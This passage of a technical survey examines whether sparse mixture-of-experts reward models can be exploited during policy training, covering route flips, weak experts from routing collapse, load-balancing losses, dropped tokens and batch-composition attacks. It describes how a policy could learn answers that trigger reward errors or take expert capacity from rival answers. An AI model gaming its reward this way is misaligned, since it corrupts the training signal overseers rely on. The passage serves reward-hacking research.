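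Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the router and the experts separately. Their image classifiers had four experts, each a complete network. They searched for pixel changes that altered the weights the router gave the experts, and separately for changes that made the experts wrong. They searched with projected gradient descent (PGD) and the stronger AutoAttack.

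| Images and search method | Accuracy, no attack | Router attacked | Experts attacked | Whole model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92.1% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 92.1% | 55.2% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 82.1% | 59.0% | 29.2% | 34.5% |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 82.1% | 59.0% | 26.1% | 14.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are the weak point. The router still looks far from safe, since attacking it lowered accuracy by 23 to 37 points. Some of that loss may come from the experts, though, because they received the altered images too. An attack on the whole model could use any change that an attack on the experts finds, so it should do at least as much harm. On CIFAR-10 it did much less, as the last column shows, which means that the search missed stronger attacks. The figures for the router may understate its vulnerability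 for the same reason.

*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of video classifiers, supports that suspicion. The study used a model that sends each clip to one expert and had already been trained on attacked videos. Under a conventional attack on the router, the model's accuracy stayed above 42%. An attack that aimed to steer clips to the expert that the router ranked lowest was more effective by nearly 24%. Attacking the router and the experts together was even more effective.

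These results agree more closely with the jump formula than with one another. In the video model, $k$ is 1 and each expert is a whole network, so a flip replaces everything the model computes about the clip. V-MoE blends two experts in each sparse layer, and the rest of the network is the same whichever experts are chosen. A sparse reward model built from a modern language model is closer to V-MoE in this respect, but it has more experts per token and more layers. The attackers in all three studies could use the model's internal gradients, which a policy cannot.

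### From a layer to a reward score

In a scalar reward model, the final head multiplies the network's last state by a learned vector $v$. Suppose a flip occurs in the last sparse layer, on the token that the head reads. Leaving aside any final rescaling, the score changes by

$$\Delta r = g\; v\cdot\big(E_C(x) - E_B(x)\big),$$

where $g$ is the tied gate weight. If one expert at full weight would add 0.8 to the score and the other would subtract 0.2, then with $k = 8$ the jump is at most 0.125. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that turns an even choice between two answers into a 53% preference.

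Flips on earlier tokens or in earlier layers affect the score indirectly, and there may be many of them. At the rate Ma and colleagues found, a 300-token answer would have about 1,800 routing differences between two engines. Suppose, for illustration, that each changes the score by 0.005. The total change is typically about 0.2 if their directions are independent, and 9 if they all move the score in the same direction. The near-cancellation in Gu's models makes the smaller figure more plausible for flips caused by rounding, but it doesn't show whether a policy could learn to produce flips that move the score in the same direction.

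A generative reward model that always writes its most likely token is protected unless two tokens are nearly level. Let the leading token have probability $a$ and the runner-up $b$. The smallest KL divergence that can bring them level, as Wang shows, is

$$a\ln\frac{2a}{a+b} + b\ln\frac{2b}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a judge about to write a score gives "4" a probability of 50% and "3" a probability of 40%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.0056, about 17 times what the single swap in Qwen3-30B-A3B produced. If the probabilities are 46% and 44%, the formula gives 0.0002, which is less than that swap produced, so a swap of the same size could change the score by a whole point.

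When a judge reasons before it scores, this risk arises at many tokens. If 7% of the judge's tokens are as uncertain as the last group in the mathematics study, a 500-token assessment contains about 35 places where the choice of experts could easily change a word and, with it, the rest of the assessment. Many judges also sample their words partly at random, so their scores for the same answer already vary between runs. For these judges, the relevant effect is the change in the average score, which cannot be measured from a single pair of assessments.

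## Whether routing collapse and load-balancing losses create weak experts

A route flip changes a score most when the two experts disagree, and they may disagree because one has learned much less than the other. Routing collapse produces such weak experts. Developers usually prevent collapse with a load-balancing loss, but a strong one can distort the routing in other ways. Nearly all the evidence on both problems comes from ordinary language models and image classifiers.

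### How collapse feeds itself

Random starting weights give some experts higher router scores than others before training begins. Only the chosen experts receive a gradient, so these experts improve first and the router learns to choose them more often. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) express an expert's average gradient as its gradient on the tokens it processes, multiplied by its chance of selection. An expert with a 1% chance therefore learns from a tenth as many tokens as one with a 10% chance.

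Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the feedback loop to two experts. At each step a softmax with temperature $T$ picks one of them. The chosen expert's router score rises in proportion to $a$, and both scores decay at rate $\gamma$. When the steps are small, the gap $y$ between the two scores follows

$$\dot y = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h.$$

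The $\tanh$ term is the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens, and $h$ is a constant external bias toward one expert, for example from lopsided data. The rule reinforces an expert just for being chosen, whereas real training reinforces it through better performance.

With no outside preference, an even split is stable only if $a \le 2\gamma T$. If $\gamma = T = 1$, the threshold is 2. At $a = 1.5$ any gap between the experts disappears, but at $a = 3$ a small accidental gap grows until one expert processes 93% of the tokens and the other 7%. Removing the cause of the gap does not reverse the collapse. A steady push towards the neglected expert has no lasting effect until it exceeds 0.415, and then the router jumps to favouring that expert instead of settling at an even split. A penalty on uneven load reduces $a$ by the strength of the penalty, so a penalty of 1 lowers $a$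 from 3 to 2 and prevents collapse.

Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts and hard top-1 selection. With a strong outside preference, weak penalties hardly changed the collapse, but penalties above a certain strength reduced both the imbalance and the error. In a test on handwritten digits, collapse lowered accuracy only because the experts were deliberately made too narrow to do the whole task alone. Hard selection also produced experts that received no tokens and rarely recovered, which the smooth equation does not capture.

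### What the usual loss rewards

The most common remedy is the loss from *Switch Transformers*. For $N$ experts, let $f_i$ be expert $i$'s share of the selections in a batch and $P_i$ its average router probability. Then

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

With four experts and perfect balance, the loss is $4 \times 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 1.0$. If the selection shares and the probabilities are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it rises to $4 \times (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08$. Developers multiply this loss by a small coefficient and add it to the main loss. The selection counts have no gradient, so training acts through the probabilities, lowering those of busy experts and raising those of idle ones. The formula does not include the experts' outputs. Yoon and colleagues point out that the loss can get more experts trained but gives the router no information about whether another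 expert would have handled a token better.

A low value does not guarantee an even load, either. If each of the four experts has an average probability of 0.25, the loss is again 1.0 even when the first narrowly wins 70% of the tokens. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, show that uneven routing can produce a lower loss than perfect balance. In their example, two experts share six tokens. The first wins two tokens with probability 1, and the second wins four with probability 0.6. The selection shares are 1/3 and 2/3, the average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is 0.93. They call this pattern Token Gerrymandering, because the router concentrates one expert's probability on a few tokens that it wins decisively. In an extreme construction with 64 experts, 48 of them idle, the loss falls to 0.08. Su and Liu (2026),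 in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE*, prove that the loss reliably measures how evenly the router spreads its probability only when selection shares and average probabilities are close.

Tao and colleagues also saw the loss and the load diverge in a real training run. They trained a language model with 64 experts per sparse layer, $k = 4$, and a coefficient of 0.05. From step 17,000, they ran a second copy with the coefficient cut to 0.005.

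| Coefficient and period | Next-token loss | Balancing loss per layer | Busiest expert's load, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, soon after step 17,000 | 2.47 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 0.05, after step 24,000 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 6.3 |
| 0.005, soon after step 17,000 | 2.47 | about 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.005, after step 24,000 | 2.36 | about 1 | 2.5 |

With the larger coefficient, the combined training loss kept falling while both the predictions and the balance got worse. This is overoptimization on a small scale, with the balancing loss as the proxy. The result comes from a single configuration, and the logs lack the measurements to confirm that the cause was experts winning tokens by narrow margins. If it was, many tokens would have small router margins, so a strong balancing loss could make route flips easier while appearing to succeed.

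### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, drop the loss and adjust the selection directly. The router adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when it picks the top $k$, but ignores the biases when it computes gate weights. After each batch,

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c - c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received, $\bar c$ is the average over experts, and $u$ is a small step such as 0.001.

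In the opening section's four-expert layer, B took the last place with a score of 1.0, and C missed it with 0.9. If B is overloaded and C underloaded in every batch, the gap between their selection scores shrinks by 0.002 per batch, and C replaces B on that token after about 50 batches. The gate weights still come from the original scores, so two experts that tie for selection can have different gate weights, and the simple jump formula no longer holds exactly.

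In a language model with 1 billion parameters, the bias reduced the busiest expert's excess over the average load from 72% to 4%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50, and results at 3 billion parameters were similar. The rule responds to actual token counts, so a router cannot satisfy it just by keeping winning margins small. The rule can still send tokens to experts that the router scores lower.

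The two methods also produce different routers. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares language models trained each way and reports that the loss made the experts' router vectors nearly three times more similar than the bias did. Similar vectors bring the router scores closer together, but the scores also respond less to a change in the input, so flips need not become more frequent. The flips may become larger, because closer scores give the last expert chosen a gate weight nearer to its maximum of $1/k$.

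### How weak experts could help a policy

Partial collapse is the most worrying case for a reward model. In Kiselev's example, the neglected expert sees 7% of the tokens instead of 50%. By the square-root rule used earlier, its errors are about 2.7 times as large as with an even split. Tests on ordinary answers would seldom reveal these errors, but a policy that learned to write answers that are routed to that expert could benefit from them every time.

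A neglected expert in a reward model would keep its weights from pretraining, so it would not be random. The more likely problem is that preference training adapts the scoring head to the outputs of frequently used experts, and the head may score the outputs of a rarely used expert inaccurately.

Complete collapse is safer in this respect. If the same $k$ experts process every token, the others never run and the routing never changes, so the reward model behaves like a smaller dense one. It avoids errors from switching between experts but loses the extra capacity that might have protected it.

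Strong load balancing trains every expert but may separate similar inputs. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) describes how the balancing loss pushes tokens across routing boundaries, so that tokens near a boundary may switch experts repeatedly during training. Two nearly identical answers could then be routed to experts that learned from different examples, and their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

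Balancing can also leave experts redundant. *Expert Race* (2025) gives a toy case with four experts, two per token, in which experts 1 and 2 always receive the same tokens as each other, as do experts 3 and 4. The load is even, but the layer uses only two distinct pairs of experts. In a reward model, switching between duplicate experts is harmless, but the duplicates add no useful capacity. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) argues that nearly uniform routing causes both redundancy and frequent switching, although it infers the switching from the redundancy instead of counting how often the chosen expert changes.

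*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a perfectly balanced division of tokens exists even when experts are strongly specialized, but it does not prove that training will reach it.

### Balancing within one answer or across many

The effect of a balancing loss depends heavily on which tokens it is computed over. Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches, often of only a few sequences, and many training frameworks compute the loss within each one. If a micro-batch contains only code, the loss penalizes the router for spreading that code unevenly over the experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, instead combined the selection counts from many micro-batches before computing the loss. The table gives results for three language models.

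| Total and active parameters | Sequences counted together | Average perplexity | Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 0.6B | 4 | 8.167 | 13.6 |
| 3.4B, 0.6B | 512 | 8.038 | 15.3 |
| 15B, 2.5B | 16 | 5.778 | 48.1 |
| 15B, 2.5B | 512 | 5.603 | 54.3 |
| 43B, 6.6B | 8 | 5.862 | 42.1 |
| 43B, 6.6B | 128, plus counts carried over between micro-batches | 5.779 | 46.3 |

Experts also specialized more with broad balancing. Many processed over 20% of the mathematics tokens, whereas with narrow balancing no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in any subject compared. Lowering the coefficient of the narrow loss did not close the gap in perplexity.

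To find out why breadth helped, Qiu and colleagues computed the load-balancing loss on a micro-batch-sized random sample of tokens from the whole batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch. The variety of the text therefore mattered much more than the number of tokens.

Tao and colleagues treat the choice of which tokens to count as part of the training objective, because counting across sequences lets uneven expert use in one offset uneven use in another. Their failed run balanced each sequence separately, the strictest option. But counting more tokens does not fix the loss itself, since an uneven load can still be hidden when experts are chosen by narrow margins.

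Preference training is especially vulnerable to the effects of balancing expert load over small batches. The two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they usually share a subject and a language, and a micro-batch may hold only a few pairs. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that balancing over so little text forces closely related tokens to different experts. In a reward model, those may be the tokens that the two answers share and that the model has to judge consistently.

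Chance adds to the problem when answers are short. With 8 of 128 experts chosen per token, two 300-token answers give each expert about 38 tokens on average. Even with random routing, these counts would typically vary by about 16%, and the load-balancing loss would penalize that variation. The random samples in Qiu's experiment contained at least 8,000 tokens, where the same variation is about 4%, so they do not show that the noise is harmless at 600 tokens.

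Load balancing can also fail in the last layer of a scalar reward model, where usually only the final token's experts affect the score. In a 300-token answer, the balancing loss counts that token as one of 300, so the layer could balance its load across all the tokens and still send nearly every final token to the same few experts.

The scope of load balancing in pretraining probably matters too, because routing settles early. When Qiu and colleagues switched a run from narrow to broad balancing a tenth of the way through, it gained only about half the improvement that broad balancing gave from the start. Switching from broad to narrow at the halfway point lost almost all of that improvement. A reward model may therefore inherit poor specialization that preference training cannot fix, and narrow balancing during preference training might damage good specialization. Any such damage would be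 smaller than in the halfway switch, because preference training is far shorter than half a pretraining run.

### Two tests on image classifiers

The closest robustness experiments used image classifiers. Puigcerver and colleagues tested whether an attacker could gain by overloading some of V-MoE's experts, which may ignore tokens beyond a fixed limit. Their attack changed pixels to raise both the balancing losses and the classification loss. It was not significantly more harmful than an attack on the classification loss alone, on either JFT-300M or ImageNet.

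That is mildly reassuring, but the attack weighted the balancing losses the same as in training, and a larger weight might have changed the routing more. The experiment also tested whether an attacker can exploit imbalance in a finished model. It did not compare models trained with weak and strong balancing, so it provides little evidence about whether balancing had left some experts weaker than others.

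In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) did examine single experts. They replaced parts of ResNet image classifiers with sparse layers and trained the models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Some models used the Switch loss, and others used an entropy loss, which rewards using the experts evenly on average. The Switch loss did not prevent collapse in either ordinary training or training on attacked images. The entropy loss kept several experts active, and the models trained with it generally withstood attacks better.

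The researchers then bypassed the router and sent every image to one fixed expert. With the Switch loss and training on attacked images, some single experts were more accurate under attack than the complete model in three of the five model sizes. The best reached about 25%, and the strongest experts beat an ordinary ResNet by up to 7.5 percentage points. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that collapse made a few experts robust by concentrating the training on them.

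So collapse can produce strong experts as well as weak ones. The router failed because it did not consistently use an expert that resisted the attack. A policy could exploit a reward model with the same fault if it could get its answers routed away from the reliable expert. The parallel is loose, because the attacker could use the classifier's gradients and each expert was a large block of the network.

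Robustness improved with more experts up to about eight, then declined, perhaps because each expert saw too few images. This fits the concern about small preference datasets.

### Choices in fine-tuning

A developer who turns a sparse language model into a reward model must decide whether to keep the balancing loss. Results from other fine-tuning tasks slightly favour removing it. *Adaptive and Fine-grained Module-wise Expert Pruning for Efficient LoRA-MoE Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that small add-on experts trained to answer science questions reached 91.45% accuracy without the loss and 91.32% with it. The difference is negligible, but the routing had stabilized by step 100, which suggests using the loss only at the start.

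The difference was larger when He and colleagues fine-tuned language models on arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 73.1% without the load-balancing loss and 71.0% with it, and Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 63.4% without it and 60.9% with it. However, the versions without the loss also used biases to guide routing, so the loss may not account for the whole gap.

Freezing the router would break the feedback loop behind collapse, because favoured experts could no longer raise their router scores by improving. Routes could still change as training altered the token vectors that reach the router. If the developer kept the balancing loss, it would act by changing those vectors. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) questions whether one layer should have to learn to balance the experts in another. In a reward model, the same vectors also carry the information used to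 compute the score.

The arithmetic experiments indirectly support keeping the routing stable. Ordinary fine-tuning substantially changed the routers' choices. The method that He and colleagues propose left the routing almost unchanged, altered the experts' outputs more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and raised Qwen1.5-MoE's average from 56.4% to 63.3%. In a reward model, stable routing would also preserve any poor division of tasks among experts from pretraining.

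Another option is to remove rarely used experts, so that no policy can reach them. In ordinary language models, however, performance fell by more than 10% when He and colleagues kept only the most-used 75% of experts, so rarely used experts are not necessarily weak. Their method keeps all the experts but has two of them process every token, with a gate weight that depends on the token. It also uses biases to push less useful experts towards inactivity, the opposite of load balancing. In a reward model this would keep most text away from poorly trained experts, but an answer could still reach one by raising its router score enough to overcome the bias.

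These comparisons all measure accuracy on fixed tasks, not gold reward under a trained policy. *PrefMoE* uses a balancing penalty in a reward model, but on a soft blend in which every expert contributes. For reward models with token-level routing, nobody appears to have published how evenly preference training uses the experts, or whether a policy's later answers shift towards text that the neglected experts process. It is also unknown how accurately the reward model scores that text.

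## Whether dropped tokens and batch composition can move a score

A balancing loss makes overloaded experts less common but cannot rule them out, so some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert may process per batch. Under such a cap, an answer's score can depend on which other answers share its batch. In a dense reward model, only rounding can cause this dependence. The experiments below all used language models that write text, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on a reward model's score.

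### How an expert runs out of places

Suppose a batch holds $T$ tokens and a layer has $N$ experts, of which each token uses $k$. With perfectly even routing, each expert would receive $kT/N$ tokens. The capacity factor $C$ sets the cap as a multiple of that number:

$$\text{capacity} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C\,k\,T}{N}\right).$$

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts, $k = 2$ and $C = 1.25$, an even load is 256 tokens per expert, and each expert has 320 places. If the router assigns 400 tokens to one expert, that expert processes 320 and drops 80. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) calculates capacity this way. Zoph and colleagues leave out $k$, which would give only 160 places here, so the same capacity factor can mean different caps in different papers.

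A dropped token stays in the text but skips the expert that is full. The residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carries the token to the next layer. With $k = 2$, the token often loses one expert and keeps the other. In the opening section's four-expert layer, losing expert B lowers the output from 0.56 to 0.29, and losing expert A lowers it to 0.27, if the remaining gate weight stays the same. Dropping can remove the top-ranked expert without replacing it, whereas a flip at a tie replaces only the last expert chosen. For this reason, *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) argues that a drop rate is informative only if it is weighted by the size of the lost output.

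A shared expert limits the damage from dropped tokens. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models in which experts choose tokens instead of tokens choosing experts. Depending on the version, about 3% or 8% of tokens in an average layer reached no routed expert, but the shared experts still processed all of them.

A token's position in the batch often determines whether an overloaded expert drops it. The software usually assigns every token to its first-choice expert in batch order, then does the same for second choices. Suppose the 1,024 tokens form four answers of 256 tokens, and the overloaded expert is the first choice of 100 tokens in each. The first three answers take 300 places, so the fourth gets the remaining 20 and loses 80. It would have lost none at the front of the batch. In a scalar reward model, an answer's score comes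 from its final token, which is also the last of that answer's tokens to be assigned in each round.

An expert can instead keep the tokens with the highest router scores. A token's position then no longer matters, but the other answers still do, because the expert keeps a token only if fewer than 320 others have higher scores.

### What dropping does to accuracy

In 2022, Zoph and colleagues fine-tuned a sparse language model on SuperGLUE with several capacity factors, with and without the balancing loss.

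| Balancing loss | Capacity factor in training | Capacity factor in evaluation | Tokens dropped | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.75 | 2.0 | 10.6% | 86.5 |
| Yes | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 86.7 |
| Yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0% | 85.8 |
| Yes | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.0% | 86.4 |
| No | 0.75 | 2.0 | 15.6% | 85.7 |
| No | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.9% | 85.8 |
| No | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4% | 85.9 |
| No | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.0% | 86.4 |

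Dropping 10 to 15% of tokens barely changed the score. Runs with the balancing loss averaged 0.4 points higher, but the whole advantage came from the two lowest training capacities. The table shows that a model can learn well while experts drop tokens. It provides little evidence about the effect of dropping tokens when a model scores answers, because the capacity factor in evaluation was always at least 2.0.

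He, Cai and colleagues (*Capacity-Aware Inference*, 2025) tested that case by capping the number of tokens each expert in OLMoE could process, after the model had been trained. Without a cap, the model averaged 64.0 on eight benchmarks. The table shows its average under three rules for choosing which tokens to drop.

| Capacity factor | Drop the latest in the batch | Drop at random | Drop the lowest router scores |
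|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5 | 55.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| 1.0 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 61.1 |

Some of OLMoE's experts received more than seven times the average load, so they dropped tokens even at a capacity factor of 2.0. At a capacity factor of 1.0, dropping tokens by batch order lowered performance by 12 points, compared with 3 points when dropping them by router score.

A stable average can also hide large changes to single answers. Two runs that each get 86% of questions right could differ on as many as 28% of them. In *CIPHER-MoE*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GLM-5, a language model with 744 billion parameters, on operations research problems. Dropping tokens in training moved its average on four benchmarks from 63.1 to 63.9, but one benchmark rose by 5.2 points and another fell by 3.5. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of this. Policy training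 uses the score of each answer, and dropping tokens can reverse the order of two answers by raising one score and lowering the other, even if average accuracy stays the same.

### When one input changes the output for another

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed that other inputs in a batch can change a language model's output for a given input. They call their experiment a proof of concept in a toy setting, and it depends on strong assumptions. The adversary controls every other input in the batch, can place the target input last, and can see the model's output scores. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, doesn't cap the number of tokens per expert by default, so the researchers limited each expert to 38 of the batch's 96 tokens.

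Under these conditions, the other inputs changed the model's most likely answer to a one-digit addition from right to wrong. The attack failed when each expert could take at least half the tokens in the batch, which corresponds to a capacity factor of 2, and when the target came first in the batch. Later inputs can still take a first-placed target's spot at its second-choice expert, because the software assigns every token's first choice before any second choice.

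Removing the cap eliminates this dependence. Hayes and colleagues also tested a larger capacity factor, a random batch order, and sampling experts in proportion to their gate weights. Each stopped the attack, though none guarantees protection. For reward models, random order looks the most useful, because it turns a consistent advantage for some positions into noise that a policy cannot learn from. Sampling experts would add noise to every score, including those of answers that lose no tokens. Another suggestion is to process sensitive inputs twice in different orders and investigate any large difference, which doubles the computation.

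### Answers that compete for the same experts

Reward scoring can create some of these conditions without an adversary. One policy writes many or all of the answers in a batch, and several usually respond to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares the answers to each prompt by subtracting their mean reward from each answer's reward and usually dividing the result by the standard deviation of their rewards.

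If dropping lowers every score in the group equally, subtracting the mean removes the error. Suppose instead that four equally good answers should each score 1.0, but the last one loses 0.2 because experts drop some of its tokens. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.087, so training treats three answers as 0.58 standard deviations above average and the fourth as 1.73 below. A loss of 0.002 would produce the same two results, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the error. Small errors from dropping therefore matter most when the answers are nearly tied.

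If the order of answers is random, these errors are noise. The risk is greater when position correlates with a feature of the answer. For example, software that sorts answers by length to reduce padding could put the longest ones last, where experts drop the most tokens. Length would then affect the score through dropping, and a policy could learn to exploit that. It might learn to write longer answers if dropping tended to raise the score, or shorter ones if dropping tended to lower it.

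An answer could also gain by taking expert capacity from other answers in its batch, since lowering their scores raises its own relative reward. Training would reinforce whatever habit caused this. As the habit spread through the policy's answers, the relative gain would shrink, but any damage to the answers' quality would remain. No experiment has tested this, and a policy would have to discover the habit from rewards alone.

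Repetitive text could plausibly move a score through dropped tokens or batch composition. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 current sparse language models and found that repetitive text concentrates the routing. Repeated tokens have nearly identical internal states, so the router sends them to the same few experts. In the two models tested for length, the effect persisted from 100 to 16,384 tokens. On eight-GPU systems, it made users wait 20% to 148% longer for the first token. The study did not test whether other users' outputs changed.

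Overoptimized policies can become repetitive too, although they are more likely to repeat phrases than single tokens, and repeated phrases would probably concentrate the routing less. In an extreme case, one answer in the same batch of four repeats a single token. In a layer with 128 experts, $k = 8$ and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 80 places. The repetitive answer sends all 256 of its tokens to the same eight experts, which must drop at least 69% of those assignments. The other three answers can lose at most about 6% of theirs if their own routing is even. Most of the lost computation would therefore belong to the repetitive answer. This loss need not lower its score, because the dropped computation might have penalized the repetition.

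Small batches make overload less predictable. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that expert loads in a sparse policy stayed stable from one training step to the next but fluctuated sharply between the micro-batches within a step. *ReLibra* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the busiest experts usually changed from one micro-batch to the next when training mixed subjects. It also notes that developers remove balancing mechanisms during reinforcement learning. Both studies measured policies, but if a capped reward model behaves similarly, an answer could lose many tokens in one micro-batch and none in another.

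### Which current systems drop tokens

Many current systems are dropless, meaning each expert processes every token the router assigns to it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with no cap on tokens per expert. Its developers saw no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5 in short runs, and dropless training was at first about 15% slower per step than training with a factor of 1.5. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also uses dropless routing, after it performed about as well as the default in preliminary tests with 256 to 1,024 experts. The small models in *MoE Pretraining* (2026) had a capacity factor of 1.25 in training but dropped no tokens in evaluation.

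Dropless routing is common when models are in use, according to He and colleagues. It makes every device wait for the busiest expert. Huang and colleagues measured delays consistent with this in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. Engineers can reduce the waiting without dropping tokens. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) treats mild imbalance as natural in a well-trained model and handles it in the system software without changing the routing. On Apple chips that need fixed-size inputs, *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) adds padding instead of dropping tokens.

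For a reward model on a dropless system with ordinary top-k routing, other answers in the batch can affect a score only through small numerical differences. These differences can still matter for a judge that writes text. Verma (2026) found in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that changing only the attention software within one engine altered the generated text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

Dropped tokens remain a concern in systems that speed up prefill, the stage in which a model processes its whole input at once, by capping the number of tokens each expert handles. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter language model with a capacity factor of 1.25 during prefill. The capped model ran 1.53 times as fast as a conventional dropless one. In a comparison of two reinforcement learning runs, the capped version remained broadly competitive but did worse on some benchmarks. A cap on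 prefill would affect a reward model more than a chatbot, because a scalar reward model does all its work in prefill and a generative judge processes the answers it compares during that stage.

Token dropping has also returned in fine-tuning. When Li, Meng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on specialized data, 10% of the experts received more than 88% of the load. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of memory on their hardware without a cap. A developer who fine-tuned a reward model with a cap could still remove it when scoring answers. The batch could then not affect scores through dropping, but the experts would process tokens they had never trained on.

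A generative judge's verdict can also depend on the batch when no tokens are dropped. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, speed up text generation by guaranteeing each token only its top few experts and filling its remaining expert slots with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. They tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model from which NVIDIA built its judge. With five guaranteed experts and no borrowing, the model scored 53.5 on a coding benchmark. Borrowing within a batch of 16 raised the score to 66.1, close to the 68.5 of ordinary routing. A judge that used this method would have nothing to borrow in a batch of one, so its verdict on the same pair of answers could depend on how many other pairs it was judging at the same time.

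## What policy training can find, and what happened when it was tried

Route flips, undertrained experts and dropped tokens could each cause errors in a reward score. An error lowers the policy's quality only if training finds answers that trigger it and makes those answers more common. The theory of which errors training can find covers reward signals in general, including both dense and sparse reward models. Few experiments have trained a policy against a sparse reward model and checked the result independently. The main ones are a small academic study and two laboratory reports.

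### How much a rare answer can gain

The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective from the opening section is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose that a certain kind of answer has a total probability of one in a million, that the reward model overrates it by 1 point, and that all other answers score the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the error multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. After rescaling, it makes up 2.2% of the policy's answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is 485 million and the overrated kind makes up 99.8%.

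For an answer with starting probability $p$, the error that brings its share to one half is

$$\delta = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At one in a million this is $13.8\,\beta$, or 1.38 points for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.14 for $\beta = 0.01$, the coefficient used in *UMM-RM*. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an error of 0.14 turns an even choice into a 53% preference. If training reached the exact solution with a penalty this weak, even small routing errors on very rare answers could dominate the policy.

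Best-of-$n$ sampling is more limited because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most $n$. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-$n$ can return only what the base policy wrote, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws. To match the factor of 22,000, the policy would have to write at least 22,000 answers to one prompt.

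### What sampling leaves out

Reinforcement learning also works from sampled answers, so it cannot reinforce one that never appears. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the training of a sparse reasoning model, describes sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. If the batch size stayed the same, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 answers. A kind of answer whose probability stayed at one in a million would have a 19% chance of appearing at least once among them. At one in 10,000, it would appear about 20 times.

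Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that rare answers have little influence even when training uses exact gradients, which take every possible answer into account. In their simplest case, the answers share no features, and the logit of answer $y$ (its score before the softmax) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer with probability 0.01 that scores 0.5 above average gains 0.005 per unit of time. An answer with probability one in a million that scores 5 above average gains 0.000005, a thousandth as much.

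The guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose the errors are at most 1 point, the answers' feature vectors have length at most 1, and the final policy must stay within 1% of the one that correct rewards would produce. After one unit of training time, the theorem covers only overrated answers whose starting probability is below about nine in ten million. After two units, the limit falls to four in 100 billion. The theorem also assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network.

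When answers share features, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of similar ones, so a policy can reach a rare exploit in stages. Suppose an expert overrates answers made up entirely of short labelled points, which the policy almost never writes. If answers with two or three such points already score slightly too high, training makes them more common, and the full pattern becomes easier to sample. The policy has no such path to an isolated error on one strange string. An expert's error is therefore easier to exploit if it grows gradually with some feature of ordinary answers.

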